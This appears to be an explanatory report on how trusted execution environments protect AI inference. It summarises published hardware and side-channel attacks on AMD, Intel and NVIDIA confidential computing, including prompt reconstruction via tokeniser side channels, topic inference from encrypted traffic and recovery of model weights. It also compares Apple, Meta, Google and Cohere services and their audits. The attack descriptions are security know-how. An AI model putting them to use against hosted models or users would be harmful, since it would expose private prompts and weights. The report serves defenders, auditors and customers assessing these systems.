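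KU Leuven (2025) made a similar argument about Battering RAM, citing maintenance staff and the large-scale government surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. The security writer Bruce Schneier acknowledged in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that these attacks require physical access, but called this "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address.

Schneier is right about the purpose many buyers have in mind, but not about the threat model vendors publish. Guards and cameras protect a server from everyone except the people the operator chooses to let in. Customers who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator have to trust it again if their protection relies on its guards. Chuang and colleagues sensibly advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud company, but that advice is hard to reconcile with how confidential computing is usually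 sold.

How much this matters depends on whom the customer wants to keep out.

A hospital that uses a large cloud company is probably worried about hackers, other customers and administrators snooping remotely. The vendors' argument fits this hospital well. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software, so a technician who can open the server but can't administer it would need an accomplice or a stolen login. A cloud company can make these attacks harder by giving the two kinds of access to different people. The hospital still has to trust the company as a whole, but it gets protection from most individuals who work there.

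The argument applies much less well when the customer fears the operator itself. An AI developer may store its weights in the data centre of a company that also builds AI models, a situation Habryka raised about Anthropic. Such a company controls the software and employs the technicians, so separating software control from physical access doesn't restrain its executives. The developer can rely on contracts, reputation and the threat of prosecution, but shouldn't count on current TEEs to stop a determined host.

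Legal compulsion poses a similar problem. A data centre's guards do little to protect a journalist who sends a chatbot documents about a government if that government can order the operator to let it in. Even an honest operator could then be unable to keep its promise. The four studies don't address whether a court could make a company attack its own hardware, which will vary by country.

Some blockchain projects are in the weakest position because they let anyone join with their own server, wherever it is, as long as it passes attestation. The owner has unlimited time alone with the server. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets from BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month, and trade ahead of other users without detection. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks therefore removes most of the protection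 that BuilderNet wanted from a TEE.

A chat company's promise that "not even we can read your prompts" may depend on who owns the servers. If the company rents them, its employees may never have physical access, so the promise can hold against them but fail against the cloud company's staff. If the company owns the data centre, some of its own staff can physically reach the servers, so the exclusion of physical attacks from the hardware's security guarantees applies to the company itself.

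### What new hardware could change

Software updates can't solve the underlying problem on existing processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption engine by updating the microcode, the processor's built-in instructions. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

A full solution would need encryption that changes on every write and a way to detect old data, both fast enough for a terabyte of memory or more. Chuang and colleagues say this needs further research. Sakurai says Intel discontinued the version of SGX that resisted these attacks, partly because of its performance. He considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware change. Intel's stronger TDX mode is already available and worth using, but it doesn't prevent the forged measurement.

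*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attacks into the back of its silicon. This apparently applies to Versal Gen 2, a line of programmable chips, rather than the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines. Even on a server processor, shielding the chip would not by itself fix the encryption of data sent from the chip to memory.

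For now, the more practical measures are meant to establish who is looking after a machine. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began requiring evidence that a server is in a trusted cloud, or accepting only processors from an approved list. AMD can give a registered cloud company's machines an attestation key that identifies the company, and Intel has proposed certificates in which a server's owner vouches for it. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does something similar for chips from several makers. The owner signs the chip's unique number, and the customer's software compares it with the number in the attestation. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

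This would stop a stranger from passing off a server at home as one in the cloud company's data centre, even with an attestation key stolen from another machine. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers, whether through mismanagement or a compromised supply chain. The extra check would help a hospital that trusts its cloud company, but it would do much less for an AI developer that fears the cloud company itself, because that company would sign the certificate.

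## What software on the host can defeat or observe

Customers buy confidential virtual machines to keep the host's software out, so a chip maker can't dismiss a break-in by that software as something it never promised to stop, the way it can dismiss a physical attack. AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) as untrusted and controlled by the cloud provider, according to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*. Valamehr (2026) of Intel writes in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that TDX is meant to protect workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders".

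Software attacks may also be easier to repeat than interposer attacks, which require someone to visit the server. A rogue administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's login, could attack through software without entering the building.

### AMD: Fabricked and the attacks that followed

SEV-SNP depends on a security processor inside the main chip to set up the protection for confidential virtual machines and sign their attestation reports. This processor reaches the server's memory through the chip's internal connections, which AMD built for performance and flexibility. The BIOS and hypervisor are trusted to configure these connections on an ordinary server, and they can still do so on a confidential server, even though its security isn't supposed to depend on trusting them.

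A group at ETH Zurich has published a series of attacks that exploit this mismatch. The first, Fabricked, became public in April 2026. It succeeded every time, and according to Tom's Hardware, it gave a malicious host full read and write access to a confidential virtual machine's memory and let the host forge attestation reports.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports another attack that gives the host the same access to memory. The attack needs only control of the hypervisor and works on a virtual machine that has passed attestation. The group's overview also lists a related attack called BreakFAST.

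Two more attacks followed in November, as reported in The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *Mior* (2026), the ETH Zurich team's summary, describes Mior as a software-only attack that can read and change protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. The memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine received attestation reports that described a harmless one. Both tests succeeded even when AMD's optional feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was on.

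Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, exposes less. They recovered a virtual machine's saved register values (the data a processor is working on at a given moment) and a disk-encryption key. They had modified the test machine to make the key easier to capture, though they say a real attacker could do it without this change. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack also exposed AMD's decrypted microcode updates and memory reserved for the server's most privileged firmware.

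A different group, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, disclosed StackWarp in January 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, StackWarp let a host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used it to reconstruct a private encryption key and get past password checks.

The table combines these accounts with AMD's security notices. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) covers Fabricked, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* covers Staleus, and *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* covers StackWarp. Zen 1 to Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD's processor design.

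| | Processors | Access assumed | Fix | Can attestation show the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Privileged control of the host | Microcode or firmware, from mid-2025 | Yes. AMD lists minimum microcode versions |
| Fabricked | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server chips | Control of the host's software | Firmware, November and December 2025 | Yes. AMD lists minimum firmware versions |
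| Staleus | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Control of the hypervisor | Firmware, November and December 2025 | AMD lists no separate version, but the fix came in the same releases as the one for Fabricked |
| Mior | Tested on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card | Security-processor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | The Hacker News gives no minimum version |
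| Skyfall | EPYC server chips | Control of the hypervisor | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | The Hacker News gives no minimum version |

The dates show when AMD released a fix or sent it to server makers. The server maker then has to build it into a BIOS update, and the cloud company has to install that update. The customer takes part in none of these steps and may distrust the cloud company, so the version number in the attestation report matters. For Fabricked, a customer can look up AMD's minimum version and refuse any server that reports a lower one. The same check should cover Staleus on the EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, because one set of firmware releases fixed both flaws there.

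AMD's descriptions of Fabricked and Staleus might not persuade a customer to act quickly. It rated them 5.9 and 4.0 out of 10, and scored both as affecting integrity but not confidentiality. Yet the published results include reading protected memory, which is a loss of confidentiality. AMD also writes that a practical attack with Staleus requires precise timing, whereas Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate on the two chips they tested. The need for precise timing may make an attack hard to develop, but the success rate is a better guide to the danger once someone has developed it. AMD did accept that Staleus was within its threat model, unlike the attacks that use interposers.

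### Intel: a flaw that worked after the check

Google reviewed Intel TDX with Intel's help in mid-2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that let a malicious host fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and four others that could leak confidential memory belonging to Intel's TDX module. Except where noted in the paper, the flaws were present in the latest production version at the time.

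The worst flaw involved live migration, which lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine to another server, for example to do maintenance. Migration can happen at any time, so according to SecurityWeek, the host could exploit the flaw at any point in the virtual machine's life and then see everything in it, decrypted. If the lawyer's app had checked the server, found nothing wrong and sent the contract, the host could still have read the contract afterwards, because the attestation described the virtual machine as it was before the attack.

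Intel told Google that it had fixed all five vulnerabilities in newer versions of the module. Attestation includes the module's security version number, so customers can tell whether a server has the fixes if their software requires a recent enough version and doesn't rely on Intel's default data, which lag by a year. In August, Intel (2026) announced updates for more TDX module flaws, which it rated high-severity.

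Google's team did its review without the source code of MCHECK, an Intel component that customers rely on to verify how the server is set up. The team calls MCHECK undocumented, closed source and complex. The review also excluded attacks based on observing a virtual machine's pattern of memory use. Other researchers have since used such attacks to recover prompts.

### Inferring prompts without decrypting memory

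*TDXRay*, a 2026 study by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, showed that a malicious host can work out what users type to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. The host observes side effects of memory use while the program converts the prompt into tokens, without reading the encrypted memory itself. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals across several families of models, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on defending the conversion step.

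The leak affected all three Intel server processors that the researchers tested, which came from successive generations. The attacker needs control of the host's software but no physical access. Tokenisation takes place on the CPU before the model runs, so a GPU's confidential mode doesn't prevent the leak. In November 2025, the team notified Intel and several companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

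This result is consistent with Intel's threat model, which excludes side channels of this kind. Intel promises to stop a malicious host from reading the virtual machine's memory, but that protection fails its purpose for the user if the host can learn nearly the whole prompt by other means. AMD's *SNPeek* is about a research toolkit for observing side channels on SEV-SNP. AMD responded that the techniques were already known.

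Intel leaves the fix to software developers. Hornetz and colleagues built one that looks up tokens with the same pattern of memory use whatever the user types. It handles the full vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.2, about 128,000 tokens. The researchers considered the slowdown acceptable because running the model still took most of the time.

To confirm this repair, customers need to know that the AI service uses a protected tokeniser, which the processor's version number doesn't show. An expert could check this if the service publishes its source code and the attested measurement matches it.

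Intel has also added defences to TDX that are meant to make such observation harder. Rauscher, Wilke and Weissteiner (2025) got past them and extracted the secret used to generate one-time login codes from a single observation. They concluded that TDX needed further protection.

Side channels can expose a model's weights as well as its users' prompts. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes recovering a neural network's weights through channels that an attacker who controls the host can manipulate. A developer that encrypts its weights and releases the key only to an attested enclave would therefore still have to consider whether the program leaks the weights after decrypting them.

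### What outsiders know about NVIDIA's confidential mode

The attacks so far target CPUs, but a large model runs mostly on GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to protect the GPUs' memory and calculations.

Independent researchers have established fairly little about how well NVIDIA's chips protect data from the host. TEE.fail showed that a dishonest host could present a genuine GPU report from another computer, and TDXRay showed that prompts can leak before they reach the GPU. Neither result breaks the protection inside an NVIDIA chip. Few studies test CPU and GPU protection together.

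Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues write in *SpliTEE* (2026) that specifications for NVIDIA's confidential computing mode are scarce, which makes its security difficult to analyse. They also cite reports that GPU memory is not encrypted, unlike the memory of a CPU-based TEE. Unencrypted memory is mainly a concern with physical attacks. Protection against hostile software depends on the GPU blocking access correctly every time, and outsiders have few published details to check whether it does.

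A short list of published breaks could mean that a design is strong or that few people have been able to study it. The Intel review suggests that access makes a large difference. Intel gave Google's team source code, documentation and guidance, and the team also had a TDX machine for live tests, which it had lacked in its previous review. Microsoft had already reviewed the same TDX version with Intel and found several vulnerabilities, yet Google found five more. If NVIDIA's mode has had less scrutiny of this kind, customers can learn little about which product is safer by comparing the number of known flaws.

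### Designs that protect only part of a model

"Uses a TEE" can also describe a system that runs most of the model outside one. Some designs disguise the weights, send the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU and keep only the secrets needed to undo the disguise inside the TEE. This lets a developer run a private model on a customer's device without putting the entire model in a slow TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) shows that many such designs reuse secret values to save time, and that this lets the device's owner recover the weights. The researchers recovered the secrets for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes, and report that the attack also works at 405 billion parameters. They also bypassed the checks that two other systems, Soter and TSQP, use to detect tampering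 with the GPU's calculations. They assumed a perfect TEE, so a better processor would not prevent the attacks. Their result doesn't apply to a service that runs the whole model in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, but a customer told only that a model is "protected by a TEE" can't tell which arrangement is in use.

### What encrypted replies reveal on the network

Chat services usually send an answer to the user in a series of small messages as the model writes it. Even if every TEE works and encryption hides the words, anyone who can watch the connection can see the size of each message and when it was sent. That could include an internet provider, a government that taps the network or the cloud company that hosts the model.

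In 2025, CyberInsider reported on Whisper Leak, a study by Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or. They collected encrypted traffic from 28 language models, with more than 21,000 queries for each, and trained classifiers to recognise sensitive topics from packet sizes and timing alone. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct.

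A classifier that scores well on a balanced test can still be useless for surveillance. If only one conversation in 10,000 concerns the chosen topic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 100 false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or also considered a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to each relevant one. For many models, they could set the classifier so that every alarm was correct and it still found 5–20% of the relevant conversations. An agency looking for people who ask about money laundering would miss most of them, but would have good reason to investigate those it found.

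Whisper Leak recovered only the topics of conversations. Someone watching the lawyer's connection with a classifier trained to detect that topic might learn that the conversation was about a merger, but would not see the text of the contract. TDXRay reveals much more but requires control of the host, whereas Whisper Leak requires only the ability to watch the traffic.

The researchers tried three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens at a time and inserting extra messages. Each made the classifiers less accurate, but none removed the leak completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections by the time the study came out. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to the data they send, so that message size tracks word length less closely.

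Without much help from the provider, an outside expert can record the encrypted traffic from their own conversations and test whether its size and timing still reveal the topic. This is easier to verify than most claims about confidential inference, which concern machines that the expert can't reach.

### What the record implies about a patched server

A server with current firmware should resist the published attacks that the firmware addresses, and a customer who enforces AMD's minimum versions is protected against Fabricked. But several fixes left other attacks possible. Skyfall exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025, and the Fabricked fix did not prevent Mior, which is a separate flaw.

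A "fully patched" server is also protected only against flaws that the vendor knows about and has fixed. Schlüter and Shinde told AMD about Staleus in September 2025. AMD sent the fixes to server makers in November and December, and published its notice in June 2026. In October 2025, a server could have had every available update and passed a strict attestation check, and still been open to an attack that AMD already knew about. Mior is a current example, because AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware only in December 2026, weeks after the attack became public.

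Researchers will probably find more flaws. The features that Google reviewed had added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module, and the ETH Zurich group argues that the configuration of AMD's internal connections is too complex to test exhaustively. Google's team used its Gemini model to help search for flaws, and better AI tools should help both defenders and attackers find more. The number of flaws already published is a poor basis for estimating how many remain, because it also depends on how many people looked and what access they had.

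All of these results come from researchers, and the record does not show that cloud companies have been spying on their customers. Swidowski and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws they found against users of Google's confidential virtual machines, though those users would have to trust Google, the operator, on this point. SecurityWeek considered a real attack with StackWarp unlikely.

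A TEE should be judged against an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the host can read without exploiting any flaw. To read data in even an imperfect TEE, a dishonest administrator must obtain a working attack, use it before the flaw is fixed and avoid being caught. This will deter many people who might otherwise look at a customer's data, but it is less reassuring against a company or state that can pay for its own research and keep the results secret.

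How long a secret stays on the server also matters. A lawyer can wait for an update before sending the next contract, and a service that deletes each prompt after answering leaves little for a later attacker to find. But a developer's weights may be in use on the same servers for months, and a thief needs to succeed only once in that time.

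## What outsiders can inspect in confidential AI services

A processor with every known flaw fixed can still run a program that saves each prompt to the company's disks. Attestation gives the lawyer's app a measurement of that program, which is a long number. The number is useful to the lawyer only if people outside the company have matched it to code they can examine, and if the app rejects any server that reports a different one.

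### How a measurement comes to mean something

Reviewers can first check the published source code for lines that store prompts or send them elsewhere. If the build is reproducible, they can then compile that code into the same binary as the company's, which gives the same measurement. Making a build reproducible takes work because build tools often insert the current time, a folder name or a list of files in arbitrary order, and a single changed bit produces a completely different hash. Developers have to use fixed versions of every tool and library and remove these differences.

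A transparency log records the measurement of each version that the service may run. Many logs use a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the two hashes below it:

$h_{parent} = H(h_{left} \| h_{right})$

The hash at the top of the tree depends on every entry in the log. If the log has a million entries, the operator can prove that a given entry is present by supplying about 20 hashes. Anyone who kept an earlier top hash can also check that the operator has only added entries since then. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so independent monitors need to compare what they receive.

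Finally, the lawyer's app has to check that the server's measurement is in the log, and send nothing if it isn't.

Each missing part leaves a different gap:

- Without the source, reviewers have to work out what the binary does, which is slower and makes hidden functions easier to miss.
- Without a reproducible build, reviewers can approve the source while the company runs something else.
- Without a log, the company could approve a special version for one lawyer, and nobody else might ever see it.
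- Without an app that refuses unlisted versions, the source, build and log may describe software that the server isn't running.

A log leaves evidence if a company lists a harmful version, but it doesn't stop the company from doing so, and the evidence helps only if someone looks at it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit of WhatsApp's AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this standard "eventual transparency". It allows malicious code to be present as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually.

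### Four services compared

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes its first move into data centres owned by another company, Google. Google's own Private AI Compute does similar work for mobile devices, as Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group. Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted to businesses.

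Meta's Private Processing began with WhatsApp features such as message summaries. In May 2026, Meta added Incognito Chat, a private conversation with its AI assistant. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), Incognito Chat handles only text, and Meta plans a related feature, Side Chat, that will let people ask the assistant about a WhatsApp conversation they are having.

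The Meta column below is based on Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), as updated in October 2026, and the 2025 audits. The Apple column is current as of June 2026, and the Google column as of November 2025.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing, including Incognito Chat | Google Private AI Compute | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | User data stay protected even in Google's data centres | Messages are not available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else | Google uses the data only for the task the user requested | Neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read prompts or answers |
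| Hardware | Apple chips. On Google Cloud: Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs | AMD SEV-SNP and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs |
| Source or binaries published | Apple promises all binaries. The host software on Google Cloud is open source | Binaries for eligible researchers, and source for some components. Models and system prompts stay private | Hashes of the server binaries, and source for the library that encrypts connections | Source for the build process, policies and containers. Some firmware is closed |
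| Reproducible build | Not promised in the June announcement | Not fully, as of August 2025 | Not claimed | Yes, according to Cohere |
| Log | Ledger of the Google Cloud hardware, and "verifiable transparency" for software | Software log run by Cloudflare | Google's published ledger of hashes | Cohere registers measurements but describes no public log |
| Outside audit | None cited in the announcement | Trail of Bits and NCC Group, 2025 | NCC Group, 2025 | None cited in the security documentation |
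| Bug bounty | Yes, with access to live machines in a research mode | Yes | Google planned to extend its existing programme | None mentioned in the security documentation |
| Stated exclusions | None listed in the announcement | Collusion with chip makers | Exposure that Google as a whole decides on | Side channels, deep physical access, traffic patterns and interruptions of service |

Of the four, Cohere promises the most complete match between source code and measurement. It describes its build process and containers as open source and open to independent audit, but the claim would be more credible if independent experts had repeated the build and published their results. Cohere also acknowledges that some low-level firmware and virtual devices from the chip makers and the cloud platform are closed source. Attestation can show that these parts are genuine and which version is running, but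 reviewers can't read their source code.

Cohere also points customers to an optional Intel service for verifying Intel Trust Authority, which checks the attestations. This helps, but customers still rely on Intel to verify its own service.

Apple does the most to address where the hardware came from. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in its fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Apple also says it doesn't rely only on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, and that researchers must be able to inspect the host's software. Google Cloud says the two companies built this host software together and made it open source.

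In its own data centres, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the building. The move to Google's data centres puts the machines in another company's hands, but it also means that a dishonest Apple would have to get past hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. These protections were not all in place in June, when Apple wrote that it would introduce them gradually during a summer preview and publish a fuller security guide later in the year.

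### What WhatsApp's users and researchers can see

Meta's service shows that the details of a log can matter a great deal. Meta publishes a new base image for its virtual machines every week. The WhatsApp app connects only if Cloudflare has signed the image's hash, the signature is recent enough and the image isn't on a list of withdrawn versions. Meta updates that list every three hours, so the app can soon stop connecting to a flawed version that Meta has withdrawn.

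However, the log has no Merkle tree, so outsiders can't check mathematically that Cloudflare hasn't removed an entry or shown someone a different list. Trail of Bits raised this in 2025. Meta answered that an attacker would need two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would let outsiders verify entries cryptographically. The October 2026 description still describes a simple log.

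Researchers may also have to wait for the binaries. When an image contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep confidential, Meta may withhold the image for up to about 90 days, and sometimes longer. Base images expire within weeks, so Meta could replace an image before any outside researcher examines it. Meta has a good reason to wait, since publishing the fix would reveal the flaw to attackers, but the delay means the log protects users only through the threat that a bad image will be discovered later. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and that a hired reviewer examine any image it has to withhold.

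Part of a conversation can leave the enclave even when the enclave is sound and running the right binary. If a question needs current information, the AI model writes a search query, which goes unencrypted from the enclave to Meta's ordinary servers and on to a search company. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each and doesn't attach the user's identity to them. Users can see each query afterwards and turn searches off.

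The model and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) determine how much of the user's text goes into the query, and Meta keeps both private. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the binary limits queries to 100 characters, but they can't examine how the words are chosen. A query of that length can still include a sentence about an illness or a lawsuit.

WhatsApp users can also export a report showing what the app sent and the attestation it received. This feature is off by default. Researchers can use the reports to compare what different users' apps received, though few people are likely to produce one.

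### The Trail of Bits audit

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined Meta's system in February 2025, before its launch. They had the source code, the documentation and access to working machines, and spent 12 engineer-weeks. They assumed the attacker was a Meta insider with physical access to the servers. They found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or that the system kept the data afterwards, but they found 28 issues. By August, Meta had dealt with them as follows.

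| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All issues | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Trail of Bits slightly overstated Meta's fixes when it wrote on its blog that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. Meta had only partly fixed two of the high-severity issues.

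The blog describes four lessons from issues that Meta fixed. In each case, an attack could have succeeded even though the app's attestation check passed.

The virtual machine loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run extra code, such as a program that records every message, without changing the measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and restricts their values.

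The host also supplied tables describing the available hardware to the operating system, and the measurement didn't cover these either. A dishonest host could have used false tables to reach messages and keys in protected memory. Meta switched to a bootloader that compares the tables with a hash included in the measurement.

WhatsApp required a minimum firmware version on the AMD processor, but it accepted the version that the firmware itself reported. Old firmware under an attacker's control could have reported a newer version. The app now checks the version against a certificate that AMD has signed for the chip, which the firmware can't forge.

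The attestations also contained nothing to show that they were new. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have kept its attestation and connection keys, then posed as Meta's service indefinitely. To stop this, Meta added a random number from each connection to the attestations. Later research on relay attacks found that the number alone didn't tie an attestation to the connection.

Two other high-severity findings, both since fixed, involved safeguards that were present but ineffective. The app accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, so an insider could have registered a harmful version where researchers were unlikely to look. The servers running the language models also didn't check the GPUs' attestations.

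Most of the eight issues that Meta left open seem minor. They include the visible size of the model's answers and the possibility that someone records encrypted traffic now and decrypts it later with a quantum computer. One of the eight is a flaw in how the log identifies private files such as model weights. The report lists this flaw as resolved in its summary but as unresolved in its detailed results.

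Another open issue is that the step that splits text into tokens might leak users' data through a side channel. Trail of Bits warned of this but rated the problem as informational, and Meta replied that it would follow research on the subject. Hornetz and colleagues later used a leak of this kind to reconstruct prompts almost completely on Intel processors. Meta's servers use AMD processors, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it makes the informational rating look too low.

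### Why the build is still hard to reproduce

One of the two partly fixed high-severity issues was about which processors the app should trust, because Meta's log of approved machines doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with them.

The other was the lack of a reproducible build. When the audit began, Meta's staff were compiling the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched the result from internal storage. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security engineers would be highly unlikely to find.

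Meta responded by automating its builds and recording which source each binary came from. It also switched to vLLM, an open-source project, to run the language model. These changes make it much harder for one employee to secretly add malicious code, but Meta keeps the records itself. Outsiders still could not reproduce the image that handles WhatsApp messages by compiling public source, because the operating system combined public packages with programs that Meta had compiled itself. Changing one instruction in one of those programs could create a backdoor.

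NCC Group (2025) separately audited the WhatsApp summary service and reported 21 findings. One was that the host could have given the virtual machine extra network connections through which private data might leave. NCC Group concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require every file and binary to be open source and covered by attestation. Meta meets that standard only in part, because it has put far more under attestation than it has opened to the public.

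The audits also have limits. Trail of Bits didn't attempt physical attacks or review the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA or the outside services from Cloudflare and Fastly. It reviewed the code for WhatsApp's message summaries more than a year before Incognito Chat appeared. Since Meta now releases a new base image every week, the auditors' conclusions are less certain to apply to the software running in December 2026.

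### NCC Group's review of Google's service

Between spring and autumn 2025, ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's Private AI Compute, including 15 on the public summary. They examined the overall architecture, the encrypted connections, the log, and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. They didn't examine the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps.

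The most notable findings were less serious than those at Meta. Under certain conditions, an observer might use the timing of messages through the relay to identify a user. Anderson and colleagues considered this hard to exploit, and Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users hides any one person's requests. Attackers could also have overloaded parts of the system, which would interrupt the service without exposing data. Google said it was fixing two such flaws. Finally, the encrypted connection didn't cover the full record of its own setup, which might permit attacks on the protocol. NCC Group rated the overall risk as low.

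The architecture matters more to an outsider than these findings because it determines who checks the server's attestation. A WhatsApp user's phone checks it directly. In the Google system that NCC Group reviewed, the phone relied on a public key it already had. Google's key storage service held the matching private key and decrypted requests only for a server with permission from Borg Prime, the central system that manages jobs in Google's data centres. Borg Prime gave permission after checking the server's attestation.

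Google performed a genuine attestation, but it also judged the result. This arrangement can stop a rogue administrator, who would have to defeat several systems that different teams manage, but it can't stop Google from approving a server that also copies users' data. Anderson and colleagues consider the risk well controlled "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", and add that they know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google failed to use.

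Google can't entirely give up its ability to access the data, since it designs the AI chips and the chips have to read the data. Meta buys its processors from other companies, so it would need a chip maker's help or a successful attack on the hardware to get the same access. But Google could make misuse easier to discover by having phones check attestations against an outside log, which is evidently practical because Meta already does it.

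Google seems to agree. In its reply to the review, it said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from the client and the server, expand access to code and binaries, and add the service to its bug bounty programme. For the first release, it published hashes of the server binaries and let Pixel owners see when their phone had used the service. Without the binaries, outsiders can use the hashes to detect that Google has changed the software, but not to learn what the change does. In a technical brief, Google accordingly relied on the auditor's approval for the first release's external verifiability.

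### What users of Claude and ChatGPT can check

The best-known chatbots offer less to inspect. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, is a design guide. It explains which components a confidential service needs, how they should fit together and where each could fail, but it doesn't describe Anthropic's own servers or give a measurement that a Claude user could check. Anthropic's plans from February 2026 listed wider use of confidential computing only as something it might study, which also suggests that its products don't yet fully follow the paper's design.

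Hornetz and colleagues include Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference. The two companies could be using it for only one part of a system, or to protect the weights instead of the prompts. Neither company appears to promise ordinary users of Claude or ChatGPT that its staff are technically unable to read their conversations. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, uses ChatGPT as its example of a service whose operator can read what people paste into it.

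OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about giving conversations with AI legal protection similar to professional secrecy. In *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz is sympathetic but argues that the case for such protection is strongest when it rests on a credible technical foundation. A working enclave can supplement a legal ban on disclosure by leaving the company with much less to disclose.

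For now, a lawyer who uses Claude or ChatGPT can confirm that the connection to the company is encrypted. Beyond that, the lawyer depends on the company's privacy terms, a contract or an auditor's report, because the app has no published measurement to check the server's software against. A law firm that needs more assurance could choose a service with attestation, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, though the model may be weaker.

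### Is the operator still too powerful?

End-to-end encryption means that people don't have to trust the company that carries their messages. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a 2025 ACLU article by dkg, argues that Meta's Private Processing brings back this need for trust. The most worrying attacker it describes is Meta itself, which owns the servers and might act under political pressure, a legal order or financial temptation. The article cites several attacks that extract secret keys or read protected memory, including Battering RAM. It calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, "especially against adversaries as powerful as Meta themselves".

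Research since then on physical attacks has mostly strengthened this argument. Chip makers exclude such attacks from their promises, and Meta's threat model doesn't cover collusion with its hardware suppliers. Meta also acknowledges that the memory on its NVIDIA GPUs isn't encrypted, and that the links between GPUs are also unencrypted when a model needs more than one. To protect the data, it relies partly on the speed and packaging of these components, and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping the links.

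The ACLU also doubted that outsiders could inspect the system properly. Meta had offered binaries to unspecified researchers and source code for only some components, and language models are notoriously hard to audit. Meta has since explained its releases in more detail, but it still decides which researchers are eligible. The ACLU's question about who will pay for the work remains unanswered, though Meta paid for both 2025 audits of its system. A review on the scale of 12 engineer-weeks can't keep up with weekly releases, so most versions will get only a brief look unless someone funds continuous checking.

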